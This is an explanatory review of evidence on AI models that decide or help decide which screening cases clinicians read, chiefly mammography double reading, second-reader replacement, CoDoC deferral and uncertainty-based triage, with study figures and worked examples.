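# AI systems that decide which cases a clinician reads: the evidence from screening and other expert work

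## How a screening programme decides which cases a clinician reads

In some screening programmes and other expert services, a machine-learning model examines each case before or alongside a specialist, and its output determines how many specialists, if any, review the case. Researchers call it deferral when the model passes a case to a human expert instead of deciding it. Using a model this way is attractive where experts are scarce and nearly all cases are normal, as in breast cancer screening, where much of the research has been done.

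Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray examination normally with two views of each breast. England invites women every three years from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday, and Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. Few of them have cancer. Of every 1,000 women the Norwegian programme screened in 2024, it called back about 32 for further tests, and about 6 turned out to have cancer (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*).

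### Double reading and arbitration

Most European programmes use double reading, in which two readers judge each mammogram. The official English guidance, *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024), makes this mandatory. The readers are radiologists, though in England they can also be radiographers with advanced training. In the United States a single reader is the norm, according to the retrospective study *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

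In arbitration, a third reader or a small panel decides whether to recall a woman. Some services use it only when the first two readers disagree. Others use it for every case that either reader would recall, which greatly increases the workload. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied five English services. The three that arbitrated only disagreements sent between 2.7% and 3.9% of mammograms to arbitration, while the two that arbitrated every proposed recall sent 5.6% and 12.1%. Arbitrators mostly see cases that a reader has already flagged, so they can prevent unnecessary recalls but cannot find a cancer that both readers missed, a limit also noted in the *Breast screening* guidance for readers.

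Services also differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found signs that second readers who could see it copied some of the first reader's recalls. A copied recall counts as agreement, so it does not go to arbitration in a service that arbitrates only disagreements. Second reads were unblinded in this way at four of the five services in the study by Kelly and colleagues. A model that uses only the images cannot copy the first reader, which is probably one reason arbitration tends to rise when a model takes over the second read.

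Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, observe that double reading doubles the human labour in a workflow where the vast majority of examinations are negative. Britain also has a shortage of clinical radiologists, which Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, put at 30%, citing a forecast of 40% by 2028.

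### Scores and thresholds

The models are neural networks trained on stored mammograms with known outcomes. They give each new examination a score, and a higher score means a greater likelihood of cancer. Transpara, a commercial product used in several of the European studies, gives a score of up to 10, while the open-source model Mirai estimates the risk of a cancer diagnosis within a year.

A score has no effect until the programme sets a threshold, also called the operating point, at which the handling of a case changes. A workflow can have one threshold that separates recall from no recall, or several, with a different number of readers for each band of scores. Some experimental systems learn from data when to defer, instead of using a cut-off chosen by people. When people choose the cut-off for recall, lowering it catches more cancers but also recalls more healthy women, and the right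 balance depends on local equipment and capacity.

### What the studies measure

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. If TP and FN are the numbers of women with cancer whom the test flags and misses, and TN and FP are the numbers of healthy women whom it clears and flags, then sensitivity is TP / (TP + FN) and specificity is TN / (TN + FP). The recall rate is the share of all N women screened whom the programme calls back, (TP + FP) / N. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, 1,000 × TP / N. Almost everyone screened is healthy, so even a drop of one percentage point in specificity means roughly 100 more needless recalls per 10,000 women screened.

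An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. The English guidance, *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024), gives a rate of about 3 per 1,000 women screened, compared with about 9 per 1,000 for cancers found at screening. On those figures, screening finds around three quarters of the cancers diagnosed within a screening round. Most interval cancers are not reading errors. In about 80% of them, the earlier mammogram shows no visible cancer, and in another 13% the signs are so subtle that most readers would have read the mammogram as normal. Most readers would have detected the remaining 7%.

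All of these measures depend on the reference standard, which is what a study counts as the truth about each case. It might be a biopsy result or several years of follow-up. Sensitivities from studies with different follow-up therefore cannot be compared directly. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months and counted interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening round as cases that the first mammogram could have revealed. By that standard, their model's sensitivity was 0.541. When they counted only the cancers that the original screening had found, the same model's sensitivity on the same programme's mammograms was 0.913. The first human reader scored 0.437 by the 39-month standard, so the model's low figure does not mean that it was worse than a radiologist.

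The false omission rate, the share of ruled-out cases that have the disease, matters wherever a model closes cases alone. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, calculated it for Mirai on 114,229 stored mammograms from one American centre. A low threshold would have removed 36% of the caseload, including 49 cancers, a false omission rate of 0.12%. A higher threshold would have removed 75%, including 223 cancers, a rate of 0.26%. Radiologists had also missed 82 of those 223 cancers, so Bernstein and colleagues also report a net rate of 0.17%, which does not count those 82 as missed.

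Both rates look small largely because the disease is rare. Only 0.76% of the women in the whole set had cancer, so excluding mammograms at random would have produced a false omission rate of 0.76%. A false omission rate therefore means little without the number of cancers it represents, and the 223 cancers here were about a quarter of all the cancers in the data.

### Four roles for the model

In second-reader replacement, the model replaces one of the two human readers. The other still reads every mammogram, and arbitration settles disagreements between that reader and the model. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a systematic review of 13 studies, found that this was the most common design. A simpler version omits arbitration and recalls any woman the reader or the model flags.

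A programme can also use the score to decide whether one or two radiologists read an examination. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, did this with Transpara. One radiologist read the examinations with scores from 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, so every examination had at least one human reader.

Rule-out goes further, because the model classifies a case as normal and no clinician reviews it. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (Lång and colleagues, 2020) examined a commercial system for this purpose. In the rule-out studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the model ruled out between 20% and 70% of examinations. Some designs also automatically recall women with the very highest scores, but these women, unlike those ruled out, still see clinicians at the assessment clinic.

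A model used as a safety net flags cases that a reader has passed as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study that included this function. The radiologist first read the mammogram without the alert. If the radiologist judged it unsuspicious but the model's score was very high, the software marked the suspicious region and prompted a second look, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. Radiologists saw an alert in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer. The software also tagged more than half of all examinations as "normal", but radiologists still read them, so this was not rule-out.

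Many products display marks or a score while the radiologist reads, which Sossavi and colleagues class as a concurrent overlay. This may change the radiologist's conclusions, but it does not change which cases the radiologist reads.

### The same 10,000 women under each role

The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical programme that screens 10,000 women, so that double reading takes 20,000 reads. The model scores 6,000 of the examinations as low risk, and 3 of those 6,000 women have cancer.

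| Workflow | Human reads before arbitration | Change | People who read each low-risk examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 20,000 | none | 2 |
| Double reading with a safety net | 20,000, plus second looks after alerts | slightly more | 2 |
| Single reading of low-risk cases, double reading of the rest | 6,000 + 2 × 4,000 = 14,000 | 30% fewer | 1 |
| Second-reader replacement | 10,000 | 50% fewer | 1 |
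| Rule-out of low-risk cases, double reading of the rest | 2 × 4,000 = 8,000 | 60% fewer | 0 |

The false omission rate is 3 in 6,000, or 0.05%. Rule-out is the only workflow in which nobody reads the mammograms of the three women with cancer. Two readers might also have missed one or more of these cancers, so the net loss from rule-out is between zero and three. At the English detection rate, screening 10,000 women finds about 90 cancers, so losing three would mean missing about one in thirty, in exchange for 12,000 fewer reads.

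The 50% saving from replacing the second reader doesn't count arbitration, which is slow. Kelly and colleagues assumed, based on earlier timings, that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary reads. In their simulation, replacing the second reader cut reads before arbitration by 46.4% but raised arbitration reads by 60.3%, so total reading time fell by 32.1%.

Extra recalls can use up the savings even faster. Hovda and colleagues assumed that each read takes a radiologist one minute and each recall takes an hour. Replacing the second reader would then save about 167 hours over 10,000 reads, and 167 additional recalls, fewer than 2 per 100 women screened, would use up that time even without any extra arbitration. Screen-reading also took up only about 9% of radiologists' working time at Norwegian breast centres in 2024, so replacing one of the two readers would free about 4.5% of it.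 The percentage of reads saved is therefore a poor guide to how many radiologists a service can do without.

### What each kind of study can show

A simulation recalculates, on stored cases, what a workflow with AI would have decided. It can cover hundreds of thousands of women cheaply, but it assumes that readers would behave as they did before, and, as Eisemann and colleagues note, the women whom only the model flagged had no further tests, so their true status is uncertain. Reader experiments measure how clinicians judge stored cases with the model's output in front of them, but their decisions do not affect any patient's care. Records from a service in routine use cover real care, but they usually compare one period with an earlier one, and other things may have changed in between. An observational comparison can cover both workflows over the same period, but the groups may still differ.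 In PRAIM, radiologists chose when to use the AI software, and the model had tagged 59.4% of examinations as normal in the AI group against 53.3% in the control group, a difference that the analysis had to correct for. A paired study avoids this problem by applying both workflows to the same women, but each woman receives only one course of care, so the study cannot compare later outcomes such as interval cancers. Randomised trials rank highest because chance decides which workflow each woman gets, so differences between the groups over the following years can be attributed to the workflow.

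## Replacing the second reader in simulations on stored mammograms

A screening programme with double reading already holds most of the data researchers need to simulate replacing the second reader. It has the old mammograms, both readers' decisions, the outcome of any arbitration and, a few years later, a record of which women developed cancer. Researchers run the model on the old images, replace the second reader's decision with the model's, and work out what would have happened to each woman.

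### How a simulation is built

Kelly and colleagues first drew 25,000 women at random from each of five English services, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016. To confirm that a mammogram was normal, they looked for a later clear screen, except in women aged 68 and over, who would not usually be invited again. They replaced younger women who had neither a later screen nor a cancer diagnosis with similar women who had one or the other. Local databases also held fewer interval cancers than the national records, so the researchers added known interval cancers until the rates matched.

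A sample with too high a share of cancers would make arbitration look more frequent and more productive than it is. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* handled this by resampling the women without cancer until the simulated set had the real programme's rate of 5.7 cancers per 1,000.

Kelly and colleagues set a separate threshold for each service, using earlier mammograms from other women. They chose the most sensitive setting that they judged the service could tolerate. Their model cannot process some examinations, such as those of women with breast implants or those that don't have exactly four images, so the simulation keeps two human readers for these.

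The simulation keeps the first reader's recorded decision and replaces the second reader's with the model's. The old records show what would have happened more clearly for some combinations of the two decisions than for others.

| First reader | Model | Next step in the simulation | What the old records hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | No recall | Back to routine screening | The same outcome, unless the original second reader wanted a recall |
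| Recall | Recall | Recall, or arbitration where a service arbitrates every recall | A real recall or a real arbitration |
| Recall | No recall | Arbitration | A real arbitration if the original readers disagreed, otherwise often a direct recall |
| No recall | Recall | Arbitration | A real arbitration if the second reader wanted a recall, otherwise nothing |

The last row is a problem because nobody arbitrated the mammograms that both original readers passed as normal, yet every cancer that the model flags but both readers missed is in this group. Researchers can assume a decision for the missing arbitrators or, as Kelly and colleagues did, only count the cases sent to arbitration. Any assumed rule also simplifies local practice. Of the 46 English centres in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 13 used a single third reader and 33 used a group.

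In the last step, the researchers compare the simulated decisions with the cancers that doctors diagnosed during follow-up.

### Early results and the objections to them

In January 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues, at Google Health and partner institutions, published an evaluation of an earlier version of the model that Kelly and colleagues tested. Their British data covered almost 26,000 women at three NHS hospital groups, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* (2020). The model reduced false positives by 1.2 percentage points and false negatives by 2.7 points in Britain, and by 5.7 and 9.4 points in the United States. They also simulated British double reading with the model included. Accuracy was non-inferior (not worse by more than a preset margin). The second reader's workload fell by 88%, so a person would still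 have done the second read for about one mammogram in eight.

The UK National Screening Committee then commissioned a review of the evidence, *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021). The review included 12 studies with 131,822 women. It excluded simulations that combined a model with radiologists' old decisions, on the grounds that such results "do not reliably estimate radiologist behaviour when AI is applied".

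Freeman and colleagues included three studies that compared models working alone with the original radiologists. Of the 36 systems in these studies, 34 were less accurate than one radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than the consensus of two or more. Most of the 36 were entries in a single competition, the DREAM challenge. When its threshold was set to match the first radiologist's sensitivity, the best entry had a specificity of 88%, compared with 96.7% for the radiologist. McKinney's model was more accurate than the single radiologist on American mammograms, but 22.2% of the women in that sample had cancer, and the radiologist's accuracy was lower than is usual in practice. In all five smaller studies, which included 1,086 women in total, the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but the radiologists read the mammograms under laboratory conditions, which Freeman and colleagues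 considered a poor guide to clinical work.

The competition entries are now old, but accuracy still varies widely from study to study. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies of models working alone. They used the area under the curve, which measures how well a model's scores separate women with cancer from women without it across all thresholds (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The average was 0.890, but the range expected in a new setting was 0.731 to 0.960, and the year of publication did not explain the differences. A good simulation result for one product is therefore weak evidence about another. Like Freeman and colleagues, they excluded simulations with no comparison to real readings.

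Simulations of replacing the second reader give more consistent results for workload than for cancer detection. Elhakim and colleagues' Danish study, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (2024), tested the model in place of each reader in turn. Reading volume, including arbitrations, fell by about half, and recall rates stayed stable or fell. But the second readers in this programme were more experienced and more accurate than the first readers, so Elhakim and colleagues expected to miss some cancers when the model replaced the second reader at the same threshold. Compared with double reading, sensitivity in the earlier simulations they cite was lower, non-inferior or higher, depending on the threshold and the group of women.

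### Results from five English services

After exclusions, Kelly and colleagues had data on 115,973 women, 2,001 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The original screening had found 876 of these cancers, fewer than half. Another 336 were interval cancers, and the next screening round found the remaining 789.

Working alone, the model was more sensitive than the first reader (0.541 against 0.437) but slightly less specific (0.943 against 0.952). Per 1,000 women, the model flagged 9.3 with cancer and recalled 65, while the first reader flagged 7.5 and recalled 55. The model therefore flagged about two more cancers for every ten extra recalls.

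The model's specificity passed the non-inferiority test, but the margin of five percentage points was generous. The first reader wrongly recalled 4.8% of healthy women, so a model that wrongly recalled nearly twice as many could still have passed.

The model did best on first screens, where no earlier mammogram exists for comparison. Among 16,104 women at their first screen, it recalled 7.1%, against 11.8% for the first reader, and flagged slightly more cancers, though the difference in cancers could be due to chance. At later screens, readers can compare the new images with earlier ones, which the model does not use. The model flagged the most cancers at these screens but also had the highest recall rate.

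Kelly and colleagues then put the model in the second reader's place:

| | Two human readers | First reader and model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads before arbitration | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitration reads | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total time, in single reads | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

The number of reads fell by slightly less than half because two readers still read the images of about 9,000 women, which the model could not process. The total assumes that an arbitration takes five times as long as a read, based on average timings of 132 and 25 seconds in an older British study. The workflow would still save time unless an arbitration took about 25 times as long as a read. If each arbitration counted as one read, the reduction would be 43%, closer to the Danish figure.

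It is less certain whose time the model would save. In some English services, radiographers do screening reads but not arbitrations, so the model could free radiographers while giving radiologists more to do.

The human-AI workflow flagged 231 cancers that double reading had missed, and it missed 40 that double reading had flagged. Most cancers in both groups were invasive or high-grade (93% of the 231 and 88% of the 40), so the additional cancers were not merely low-risk disease. But Kelly and colleagues could only model which cancers would reach arbitration or an assessment clinic, so their detection rates include cancers that an arbitrator might have dismissed. They report that the rate rose from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 (17.7%) in services that arbitrate every recall, and from 8.5 to 10.2 (20.2%) in the others.

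### What arbitrators did with the model's recalls

Some researchers have also simulated the arbitrators' decisions, including two Australian groups, Frazer and colleagues (2024) and Marinovich and colleagues (2025). Warren and colleagues, who belong to the same research programme as Kelly, argue that such simulations cannot fully predict how people will weigh a model's opinion against a colleague's. They asked real readers to arbitrate in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

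The simulation used mammograms from 45,602 women at two of the five services. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases. They looked at the current and earlier mammograms, then at the original readers' notes. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's notes and the regions the model had marked. They also arbitrated the cases in the human arm again, so both arms had the same test conditions.

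| | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 723 cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

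Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 70 more cancers than the human arm. Afterwards it was ahead by only about nine, a difference that could be due to chance, so little remained of the earlier detection that Kelly's figures had seemed to show. The final result was non-inferior to double reading for both sensitivity and specificity, so the workflow saved reading time without a measurable loss in either.

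The arbitrators overruled the model's correct recall of 93 women with cancer, 80 of whom had interval or next-round cancers. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women. In 36, the model had not marked the cancer correctly, so the arbitrators had little reason to follow it. In 20, it had marked the cancer and other places too, and in 24 it had marked only the cancer. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, and Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have dismissed some cancers because they saw no change since the previous screen.

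Following the model more often would have meant recalling more healthy women. When it recalled a healthy woman, the arbitrators overruled it in 2,307 of 3,124 cases. About 93% of arbitrations concerned women without cancer, so the arbitrators were looking for a few subtle cancers among thousands of false alarms.

Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall. Warren and colleagues report a 40% fall in reading time across the two centres, but their published counts give about 34% at the same five-to-one ratio, which is close to Kelly's estimate.

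This experiment fills the largest gap in the simulation, but its arbitrators knew that no patient depended on their decisions, and only one of the 22 had used AI before. More experience might raise or lower their trust in the model. The first readers' decisions still came from around 2016, when each reader knew that a colleague would also read the case. A reader paired with software might become more cautious or rely on it more, and a simulation cannot detect either change. The images were also old, and when Kelly and colleagues ran the model on live cases in 2023, they had to change its threshold.

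### Follow-up in place of a biopsy

Even if an arbitrator had agreed with the model, the recall might not have led to a diagnosis. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, using a different product. After the original screen, the programme's radiologists had discussed 31 of the women at a consensus meeting and sent 16 for further tests, which found no cancer. The model gave 30 of the 119 mammograms a score of 50 or more out of 100, but 10 of those were from women who had already had further tests, so recalling them would have repeated what the programme had tried. A threshold of 50 would also be impractical, because 13.4% of women without cancer score that high.

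Women whom only the model flagged had no further tests, and Freeman and colleagues explain that short follow-up can then distort estimates of the model's accuracy. A cancer that both the readers and the model missed may not appear during follow-up, which makes the model's sensitivity look too high. A slow-growing cancer that only the model flagged may not appear either, so the study counts it as a false alarm and specificity looks too low. In seven of the 12 studies they reviewed, follow-up of women with a negative screen lasted less than two years.

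Kelly's 39-month follow-up deals with much of this problem. It greatly lowered the model's measured sensitivity but hardly changed its specificity. However, long follow-up also includes cancers that may not have been visible, or may not have existed, at the first mammogram. The model flagged about a quarter of the interval cancers and a quarter of the next-round cancers. Some of these were flagged by chance, because the model also flagged 5.7% of healthy women. It marked the exact lesion in 58.1% of the flagged interval cancers and 53.1% of the flagged next-round cancers, so it correctly located roughly one in seven of all these cancers.

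The choice of follow-up period also limits comparisons between countries. Waugh, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, counted cancers up to the next Australian screening round, which comes after two years, compared with three in England. The same model would probably have a higher sensitivity under the Australian definition because fewer new cancers have time to appear.

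Longer follow-up does not reveal overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms. If the model alone flagged such a cancer, nobody took a biopsy, and the woman may stay well for the rest of her life. The simulation counts her as a false positive, whereas in a real programme the recall might have led to treatment she did not need.

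## Whether a learned deferral rule beats the model and the clinician alone

Under a deferral rule, unlike second-reader replacement, the model decides some cases alone and clinicians decide the rest without it. The combination can be more accurate than either alone only if clinicians are right about some cases the model gets wrong and the model's output indicates which cases those are likely to be.

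### How CoDoC chooses which cases to defer

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system developed mainly at Google and DeepMind. *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023. CoDoC is a small add-on to an existing diagnostic model and does not process images itself. It leaves the model unchanged, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product that it has no right to alter.

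For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed outcome, such as a biopsy result. A few hundred cases are typically enough, according to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023).

The model flags every case above its threshold and clears every case below it, whereas clinicians flag some cases with a given score and clear others. Below the threshold, deferring helps if the clinician would catch a disease the model missed, and does harm if the clinician would flag a healthy patient. Above the threshold, deferring helps if the clinician would clear a healthy patient, and does harm if the clinician would clear a patient who has the disease. CoDoC estimates how often each of these four outcomes occurs at every score, and defers where the benefit is greater than the harm.

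Someone has to choose how much a missed disease counts against a false alarm. CoDoC expresses this as a weight λ between 0 and 1, and maximises λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity. Let m(z) be 1 if the model flags cases with score z and 0 if it clears them. Let c₁(z) be the share of diseased patients with that score whom clinicians flag, and c₀(z) the share of healthy patients with that score whom they flag. The advantage of deferring is then:

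A(z) = λ · p(z | disease) · [c₁(z) − m(z)] + (1 − λ) · p(z | healthy) · [m(z) − c₀(z)]

p(z | disease) and p(z | healthy) describe how common the score z is in each group. CoDoC defers wherever A(z) is above zero, so a deferral range starts or ends wherever the curve crosses zero.

Screening data contain few cancers, which makes these ranges hard to estimate. An older method, threshold search, tries many cut-offs on past cases and keeps the best. With few cancers, many cut-offs do equally well on those cases, so there is no good way to choose between them. CoDoC instead uses kernel density estimation, which spreads each case over the neighbouring scores and produces a smooth curve with definite crossing points. Dvijotham and colleagues chose the amount of smoothing on separate validation cases. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better with fewer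 than 1,000 cases.

### An example with three score bands

Suppose a programme has records for 10,000 women, 100 of whom had cancer. A clinician read every mammogram, and the model recalls every woman with a score above 0.5. The programme will accept up to 50 needless recalls for each extra cancer found.

| Score | Women (with cancer) | Model alone | Clinician alone | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
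| 0 to 0.3 | 8,010 (10) | 0 cancers found, 0 needless recalls | 3 found, 240 needless | Model |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 1,830 (30) | 18 found, 500 needless | 20 found, 180 needless | Clinician |
| 0.7 to 1 | 160 (60) | 60 found, 100 needless | 50 found, 40 needless | Model |
| All | 10,000 (100) | 78 found, 600 needless | 73 found, 460 needless | Combination: 80 found, 280 needless |

In the lowest band, deferring would cause 80 needless recalls for each extra cancer found, more than the programme accepts. In the middle band, the clinician finds more cancers than the model, with fewer needless recalls. In the highest band, the clinician would avoid 60 needless recalls but miss 10 cancers. The combination therefore finds more cancers than the model or the clinician alone, with fewer needless recalls, and the clinician reads only 18% of the mammograms.

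How much less the clinician reads depends heavily on how many needless recalls the programme accepts per cancer. If it accepted 100, it would be worth deferring the lowest band too, and the clinician would have to read 98% of the mammograms.

### CoDoC on mammograms

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the mammograms of 25,856 women from two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. The model was an updated version of McKinney's. They fitted some versions of the rule to improve sensitivity and others to improve specificity.

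| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with double reading, for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

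In the main result, CoDoC deferred to the full double-reading process and produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading alone, at the same false-negative rate. Human reads fell by 66%, from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. In the table, specificity rises from 96.1% to 96.9%, which means about 80 fewer needless recalls per 10,000 healthy women. That is a reduction in false positives closer to 20%, so the 25% probably comes from a slightly different setting.

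The other comparisons with double reading are less clear-cut. The version fitted for sensitivity found more cancers than double reading, but its specificity was one percentage point lower. Dvijotham and colleagues also describe deferral to a single reader as more accurate than double reading, and as needing only 15% of one reader's workload. That version was slightly more specific, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, meaning it found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. Like Kelly and colleagues, Dvijotham's team used a generous non-inferiority margin of five percentage points.

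CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, although it had no information about age. The model alone recalled too many healthy women in this group, and their scores more often fell in the range for deferral. Deferral recovered much of the lost specificity, but the combination still did not outperform the reader alone in this group.

CoDoC also beat both a single reader and the model alone in two further tests in the United States. The first used a population new to the model, and the second used a model from different developers on mammograms from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. In the second test, CoDoC matched the reader's sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, but the test set had only about 30 cancers.

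Google funded the research and employed most of the researchers. All the results come from stored cases, and Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the work as purely theoretical.

### Why only three of five tuberculosis models improved

In tuberculosis screening, a chest X-ray can determine who gets Xpert, a laboratory test on sputum. Dvijotham and colleagues used data from 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, tuning a deferral rule on half the cases and testing it on the other half. The rule chose between a radiologist's reading and the output of one of five commercial models.

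| | Model alone: sensitivity, specificity | With CoDoC: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer 1 | 90.9%, 65.6% | 90.5%, 68.3% |
| Manufacturer 2 | 89.5%, 62.5% | 89.3%, 64.2% |
| Manufacturer 3 | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| Manufacturer 4 | 91.9%, 67.9% | 90.6%, 70.8% |
| Manufacturer 5 | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

The radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%. For manufacturers 1 to 3, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with no significant loss of sensitivity. A radiologist had to read roughly one X-ray in three or four.

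For manufacturers 4 and 5, specificity seems to have risen about as much as for manufacturer 1, but sensitivity fell more. Raising a model's threshold can make the same kind of trade without a radiologist. Dvijotham and colleagues found no significant improvement over either manufacturer's model alone.

To find out whether a better rule could have helped, they estimated the best result any rule based on the score could achieve. They allowed up to ten score ranges for deferral and fitted them directly to the test cases, which would be invalid in a normal evaluation. Even then, for manufacturers 4 and 5, combining the model with the radiologists was barely better than using the model alone. These were the two most accurate models, and there was almost no score range in which the radiologists were more reliable.

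All five models were more accurate overall than the radiologists, but three still benefited from deferral because the radiologists did better in part of the score range. The limit applies only to rules based on the score alone. Two X-rays with the same score may differ in ways that affect who is more likely to be right, and a rule with access to the images might be able to use those differences.

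### Deferring when the model is uncertain

A simpler approach is to let the model decide the cases with the most extreme scores. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested this on data from the German screening programme. The model labelled examinations that scored below a low threshold as normal and flagged those above a high threshold as suspicious. For the rest, the study used the radiologists' original decisions.

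Leibig and colleagues had 1.19 million examinations from eight sites. They trained the model at six sites and also tested it at two others, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. They weighted the results to match the mix of cases in real screening.

| Two German sites not used in training | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
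| Model for confident cases, radiologist for the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The combination beat both the radiologist and the model, even though the model alone was worse than the radiologist on both measures. The model correctly closed 63.0% of examinations as normal. Its area under the curve was 0.982 on the cases it decided and 0.951 on all cases.

The results depended on the threshold. One threshold closed 73.8% of examinations and raised specificity to 95.9%, but sensitivity no longer improved. Another closed 44.5% and raised sensitivity to 93.3%, but specificity fell to 91.0%, below the radiologist's.

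The study compared the combination with one radiologist before the consensus conference, not with double reading. The data included only cancers that the programme had found at screening, so double reading had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The extra cancers that the combination found were therefore ones that one reader had missed but the programme had still found. The data could not show whether the model would catch cancers that both readers missed, or how many interval cancers it would close as normal. Vara, the company behind the model, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

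In a 2025 *Radiology* study, a team led by Sarah Verboom at Radboud University Medical Center made a stricter comparison, against double reading. The summary *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that the study covered 41,471 examinations from one Dutch screening unit, with two years of follow-up that included interval cancers. The team's non-commercial model gave each examination a malignancy score and a separate estimate of uncertainty. Two radiologists read the examination if the uncertainty was above a threshold. Otherwise the model alone decided whether to recall the woman.

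The team compared eight measures of uncertainty. The best was the entropy of the mean probability of malignancy in the most suspicious region. For a probability p, entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Using this measure therefore resembles using a middle band of scores, as the other systems do, but it relies on the probability for the most suspicious region instead of the score for the whole examination.

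The thresholds were set on half of the data and tested on the other half. Radiologists still read 61.9% of examinations. The combination had a cancer detection rate of 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7 for double reading, and a recall rate of 23.7 per 1,000, compared with 23.9. It matched but did not beat double reading, and it beat the model alone, which had a recall rate of 52.8 per 1,000 at a similar detection rate.

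Verboom and colleagues also tested a rule that ignored uncertainty and sent the examinations with the highest scores to radiologists. Radiologists had to read 91.1% of examinations to maintain the detection and recall rates. This is weaker evidence for a separate uncertainty measure than it appears, because the simpler rule let the model decide only low-scoring examinations, while the uncertainty rule also let it recall women. CoDoC used only the model's score and still removed two thirds of reads, although the model and data were different.

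The Dutch results also help explain why the gains from deferral are limited. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations where the model was uncertain. If the same cases are hard for both, passing them from the model to a radiologist corrects fewer errors.

### Which combinations beat both parties

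| Study and rule | Clinicians in the comparison | Beat the model alone? | Beat the clinicians alone? | Whose data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dvijotham and colleagues, deferral to double reading | Double reading | Yes | Yes | Two English centres |
| Dvijotham and colleagues, deferral to one reader | First reader | Yes | Yes, but less sensitive than double reading when fitted for specificity | The same two centres |
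| Dvijotham and colleagues, another developer's model | One reader | Yes | Yes | NYU Langone, about 30 cancers |
| Dvijotham and colleagues, tuberculosis | Radiologists | Three of five models | Yes | Three centres in Dhaka |
| Leibig and colleagues | One radiologist | Yes | Yes | Two German sites not used in training |
| Verboom and colleagues | Double reading | Yes | No, about equal | One Dutch screening unit |

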